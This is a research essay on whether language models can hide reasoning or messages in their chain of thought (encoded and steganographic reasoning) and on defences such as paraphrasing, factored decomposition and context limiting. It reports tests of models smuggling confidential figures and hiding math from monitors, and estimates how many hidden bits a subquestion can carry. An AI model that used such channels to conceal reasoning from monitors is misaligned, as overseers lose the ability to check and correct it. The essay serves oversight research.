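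Compressed writing is a separate problem. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra abbreviates more than earlier models and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear, although a reader can generally follow it. Some of those phrases would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. An overseer can ask the model what an unfamiliar symbol means, as Artem Karpov suggests in a post on *NEST*, though this works only if the model answers honestly. Compressed reasoning could also cause a false alarm in a paraphrase test, because accuracy falls if the paraphraser misreads a private abbreviation, even one that was not hidden.

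The terms in the literature make these cases easy to confuse. Schulz and colleagues use "encoded reasoning" for illegible reasoning that isn't disguised as innocuous text, and "steganographic reasoning" for a calculation hidden in innocuous text. They distinguish both from steganographic messaging, where a model hides a fact it already has. In an example from Astra's system card, the models had to smuggle confidential figures into a document, and GPT-5.6 Sol hid them more subtly than Astra did. This is messaging because neither model had to calculate anything in hidden form.

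OpenAI tested hidden calculation more directly by giving the models math problems to solve in secret during a programming task. The problems normally take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. OpenAI infers that Astra probably cannot do complex hidden reasoning. However, the monitor knew to look for irrelevant math, which made detection easier than it would be in practice. The test also shows what Astra can do when instructed, and a model trained for a long time under pressure to hide its reasoning might do better.

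OpenAI concludes from these results that the risk of Astra evading monitors may be largely confined to tasks that don't require a chain of thought. That is reassuring about codes, but if the institute's figures are right, the set of such tasks grew a lot between two successive models.

OpenAI hasn't established why Astra controls its reasoning so well. Reinforcement learning weakened this control in earlier open models, but Astra's control grew stronger as training went on. OpenAI is fairly confident that its graders put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that architectural changes aren't responsible. It also notes that control rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning.

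Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes alarm among outside safety experts over reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about a precedent that other companies might take further. Daniel Kokotajlo told OpenAI's chief scientist that others might do so even if OpenAI didn't. A future model that did most of its reasoning inside such loops could pass every paraphrase test, because very little of its reasoning would be in the text.

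## Limiting what each reasoning step can see

Context limiting withholds some of the text from each reasoning step, whereas a paraphraser rewrites text to destroy any message hidden in its wording. Each step receives only part of the question and of the earlier reasoning, so a step that could decode a message may never receive it. For instance, if a model hides a partial result in the wording of one step, a later step can't use the result unless it receives that text.

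In a 2022 comment on Lanham's proposal, someone from the research organization Ought described this approach. Like Lanham, Ought wanted reasoning that is legible and complete and that actually causes the answer. It tried to achieve this through "factored cognition", breaking reasoning into steps that don't share the larger context. A step that receives only a short written request can't draw on anything the request leaves out, so the requests and answers should together contain what the conclusion depends on. Ought also expected this structure to handle more complex tasks than a chain of thought that can only grow longer.

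Ought also avoided optimizing the reasoning process end to end, an option that Lanham had left open. A reward for the final answer can reinforce both the writing and the reading of a hidden code. If developers train each step only to do its own small job well, the training does not reward a signal in the wording.

Roger wrote in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* that Ought had since moved to another project and that he knew of nobody else working on factored cognition. From what he had read, Ought had mostly tried to make factored cognition systems work, without analyzing their potential safety problems.

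### One question answered in three ways

Four months after Roger's essay, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary chain of thought with two ways of splitting a question into subquestions. One worked example in the paper's prompts is a question about the maiden name of the woman married to the NBA's all-time leading scorer, with James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor as the choices.

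In an ordinary chain of thought, the model writes a single explanation, such as "The record belongs to LeBron James, his wife is Savannah Brinson, and so the answer is Brinson." The model has the question, the answer choices and all its earlier sentences in its context throughout.

Chain-of-thought decomposition also uses a single context, but the model has to write pairs of subquestions and answers. The first subquestion is who holds the record ("LeBron James"), the second is his wife's first name ("Savannah"), and the third is Savannah James's maiden name ("Brinson").

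Factored decomposition answers each subquestion in a new context. In one example, a question about basketball with four answer choices, the model first lists subquestions with gaps for the earlier answers: which player has the record, who is that player's wife, and what is her maiden name. A fresh copy of the model receives only the question about the record. The decomposing model puts that answer into the next subquestion and sends "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" to another fresh copy. The copy that answers "Brinson" receives only general instructions, some unrelated examples and the question "What is the maiden name of Savannah James?" It can't tell from these that the original question was about basketball, or what the four choices were. In the final stage, called recomposition, the model receives the original question and choices with all the subquestions and answers, and picks an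 option.

### What the separation cost and what it changed

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a chat assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3. They took 300 questions from each of four datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions require combining several facts, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

The researchers measured two kinds of unfaithfulness. To test whether the model ignored its reasoning, they cut the reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and had the model continue from there, then checked whether the final answer changed. To test whether something unstated biased the reasoning, they had the user suggest a wrong answer, or arranged the prompt's examples so that the correct choice was always A.

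| | Direct answer, with examples | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 77.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy on StrategyQA | 79.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy on OpenBookQA | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| Average accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
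| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is better) | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 16.6 points | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Accuracy lost when the examples always answer A | 7.1 points | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | gain of 2.1 points |

Factored decomposition, which answers subquestions in separate contexts, reduced average accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary chain of thought. Chain of thought gained only 6.3 points over a direct answer, so factored decomposition kept 2.1 points, or a third of the gain. It kept half or more of the gain on HotpotQA and StrategyQA, the datasets best suited to decomposition, but did worse than a direct answer on OpenBookQA. Sometimes the model wrote subquestions that made no sense without the missing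 context, then repeated them instead of fixing them.

Separating the contexts accounted for only part of the improvement in faithfulness. Decomposition in one context already produced 19.1 points of the 24-point increase in sensitivity to mistakes. Separation made a clearer difference when the researchers cut the reasoning short or had the user suggest a wrong answer. But in the recomposition prompt, the researchers also told the model that the subanswers were correct and that it should defer to them. This instruction alone would make the model more likely to follow an inserted mistake, and the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

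Withholding information from a model can look like better behavior. In another test, users introduced themselves and their opinions before asking a question, and the researchers counted how often the model disagreed with them. It disagreed in 14.7% of answers with factored decomposition and 4.7% with ordinary chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count this as greater faithfulness, because they thought the model had probably failed to word its subquestions so that it could infer the user's views.

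### What a subquestion can still carry

None of these tests looked for hidden codes, and a model that used one could score well on them. Its answer would depend on its written reasoning, so cutting that reasoning or inserting mistakes would change the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a formal version of the same standard:

I(question; answer | reasoning) ≈ 0

Under this condition, the question adds almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known. Encoded reasoning can satisfy the condition, because the hidden results also reach the answer through the text. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) requires the meaning of the reasoning to explain what the model relies on, a standard that a code would fail.

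Whether factored decomposition would stop a hidden code can therefore only be inferred from how it works. Vaniver raised the obvious weak point under *Steganography in chain of thought reasoning*, which is that the wording of a subquestion could carry hidden information about the original question. This is possible because the decomposing model sees the whole question, including any answer the user suggested, and writes every subquestion.

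In the basketball example, telling a fresh copy which of the four choices the user suggested would take two bits. The subquestion "What is the maiden name of Savannah James?" has 42 characters. If its wording could vary as freely as the open-ended answers in which Roger and Greenblatt measured about 615 bits per kilobyte, it would have room for about 26 bits. The real capacity must be lower because the subquestion's content is nearly fixed, but two bits might still fit.

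Paraphrasing the subquestions would help. Roger and Greenblatt found that about 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte remained after paraphrasing, and at that rate a 42-character subquestion would carry about 0.13 bits. This estimate is rough because their rate is an average over much longer answers, but a short subquestion also leaves little room for the repetition that a robust code needs.

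Separate contexts close a channel completely if the text that passes between them would be the same whatever the hidden fact was. One way to ensure this is to keep the fact from the copy of the model that writes the text. The copy that names LeBron James's wife doesn't receive the original question, so its answer can't encode anything about that question that the subquestion didn't already leak. Another way is to have a fixed program write the text.

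Separating contexts only narrows the channel when the model choosing the words knows the fact. In factored decomposition, the decomposing model keeps the question, its list of subquestions and all the answers in one growing context. If it hid a calculation in successive versions of the list, the separate contexts used to answer the subquestions wouldn't interrupt it. A fresh copy can also write out its reasoning before it returns a result, and that reasoning could carry a code within the copy's own context. Factored decomposition still makes a long hidden calculation harder, because the copies can exchange partial results only through short questions and answers.

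### When the format leaves nothing to choose

A strict format can remove the remaining free wording. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied language models to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each model call received only what it needed for one move. A program then extracted the move and the new position and passed the position to the next call.

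The shortest solution allows only one correct move at each point, so a correct output leaves no choice in which to hide a message. The system also sampled each step repeatedly until one output led every other by k votes, and it counted only exact matches. If a single sample is right with probability p and competes with one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

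At p = 0.99, a single model would fail after about 100 moves on average. A lead of three votes would give the whole solution about a 34% chance of having no errors, and a lead of four would raise this to about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues found that relatively small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

This supports Ought's expectation that separate steps could handle larger tasks, but only where someone can specify the steps beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues started with a given decomposition and left finding one automatically as an open problem. If a model has to divide up an unfamiliar research question, that model again chooses the words that the other steps receive.

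### Keeping the question from the final step

Context limiting can also apply at the end of the reasoning. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models that must answer from the chain of thought alone, without seeing the question again. Accuracy on the GSM8K math word problems rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a version that could still see the question. The restricted version scored 13 points lower than the unrestricted one on MMLU, but slightly higher on a set of science questions.

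A model trained this way has to rely on its reasoning to answer, but this also makes a hidden code more useful, because the step that writes the reasoning has the question and the step that answers doesn't. Ray's scenario is similar, with a clue given only to the first step. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could, in principle, hide the question or the answer in the text. They expect the KL penalty and the ordinary tendencies of training to make plain language easier to find than a code.

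As evidence, they report that reasoning written by Llama 3.1 8B also helped other models answer, including GPT-2, a much older model that they consider unable to decode a sophisticated code. The reasoning must therefore have contained useful information that other models could read. It might also have contained information that only Llama could read. Checking for that would require measuring how much more the reasoning helped Llama than the other models, as Anwar and colleagues do with their receiver and sentinel. The training also didn't penalize stating information openly, so it gave the model little incentive to hide anything.

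Other proposals from 2022 and 2023 were meant to keep the writer and the reader from learning a shared code. A commenter on Ray's post suggested having separately trained models respond to each other's thoughts, and randomly deleting parts of the reasoning during training so that a message couldn't depend on a combination of sentences. Ray agreed that separate models could be a barrier and thought that blocking gradients between steps would have a similar but weaker effect.

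A commenter under Roger's essay proposed handing a half-finished task to a different model and measuring whether performance dropped. A drop would suggest that the first model had stored something in a private format, though it could also happen because the second model was less capable. Roger found this kind of check interesting but doubted that it would work without large trade-offs, because training for performance tends to make intermediate text harder for people to interpret.

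### Separate contexts in 2026

Factored decomposition reduced accuracy when Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested it. On very long inputs, separate contexts can now improve accuracy. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long prompt outside the model, which then writes programs that inspect parts of the prompt and call language models on them. On a task that requires comparing pairs of entries in a 32,000-token input, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own and 58 with such calls. The input fitted easily into GPT-5's context, so lack of space doesn't explain the difference.

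Developers therefore have a commercial reason to use separate contexts, which removes one of the main objections from 2023. But Zhang and colleagues designed their system for performance and didn't test it for hidden codes. The main model selects the input for each call, and its programs can store one call's output and pass it to another. The main model may receive only the beginning of that output. An overseer would need a full record of every call, like the records Ought began keeping in 2022 of each substep's inputs and outputs.

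Such a record can show an overseer more than any single step has in its context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a design in which a call that solves a subproblem returns only its answer. The working stays in the complete record but never enters the context of the model that made the call. This blocks codes hidden in the working, but the wording of the answer could still carry one.

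A system that uses only small contexts can still do a lot of computation. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a recursive model with contexts of size S can solve problems that need computation exponential in S, while a model with one context would need that context to be exponentially long. This helps competitiveness, but it also means that a developer can't rule out a complex dangerous plan just by keeping every context short. Each extra call also adds a message that could contain hidden bits.

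The largest gap between these systems and Ought's proposal could come from training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to use recursive calls by having it imitate 1,000 transcripts. If a developer instead rewarded a whole network of calls for its final answer, the reward would again shape how models write and read subquestions. Roger warned in 2023 that joint training and long stretches of free text make hidden coordination possible. He gave only a 5% chance that the first AGIs would consist of small, separately trained agents doing bounded tasks. A commenter replied that at least 90% of professionally useful AI would work from fixed instructions and keep no hidden memory, because nothing else would be reliable enough. The Towers of Hanoi result supports the commenter's point about reliability, but Zhang and colleagues got their gains from a system in which a model decides how to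 delegate.

### Limits on depth, tuning and data

Developers could also limit the model itself, or how they train it. Lanham's idea of using fewer layers would force more of the reasoning into the text. This might make hidden codes more likely, because a shallow network has to store more results in its wording, or less likely, because it has fewer layers in which to read and write a code. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is stronger. Leading models have since become better at reasoning without text. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can solve much harder problems without written reasoning than its predecessor could.

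Roger suggested finding training methods that are too weak to build a code into a model. Advanced steganography probably needs parts of the network to encrypt and decrypt messages, and he thought some methods might be unable to create those parts. His examples included prompt tuning, which adjusts only an input that steers the model, and reinforcement learning that runs for only a few steps or changes only a few weights, such as those in the last layer.

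It is still unknown how weak training must be to keep a model from learning a code. In Roger and Greenblatt's experiment, 2,000 demonstrations were enough to teach GPT-3.5-Turbo a simple code, and Skaf and colleagues got a small model to substitute letters with six hours of training. Neither result shows that light training would lead a model to discover a code for hidden calculation, because the first model had examples to copy and the second produced visible new vocabulary. But the proposal offers little protection for reasoning models whose abilities come from long reinforcement learning, since a developer who kept that training weak enough to be safe might lose those abilities.

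Selecting among samples is the only method on Roger's list with a simple limit. Keeping the best of N answers can make any wording at most N times as frequent. To reliably get a particular 25-bit message that would otherwise appear only by chance, a developer would have to choose from at least 2²⁵ (about 34 million) samples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept the best of five, which allows about 2.3 bits by the same count. Selection also leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can't learn to read a code this way.

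If the developer also trains the model on the selected answers, as in Ray's scenario, ten rounds of keeping the best of five could make a wording up to 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) times as common. Selection without training could still make a current model somewhat more accurate, but it can't replace the reinforcement learning the model has already had.

Roger's remaining suggestion was to train only on text written by people, either by using old data or by filtering out model output. This would remove the route by which Gwern expected codes to spread. The suggestion has become harder to follow because developers now deliberately train on model-written text. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 transcripts from a much larger model to teach it to make recursive calls. A developer who pretrained only on human text would have a reference model with no inherited code.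 A KL penalty for diverging from that model would discourage a new code but not rule it out.
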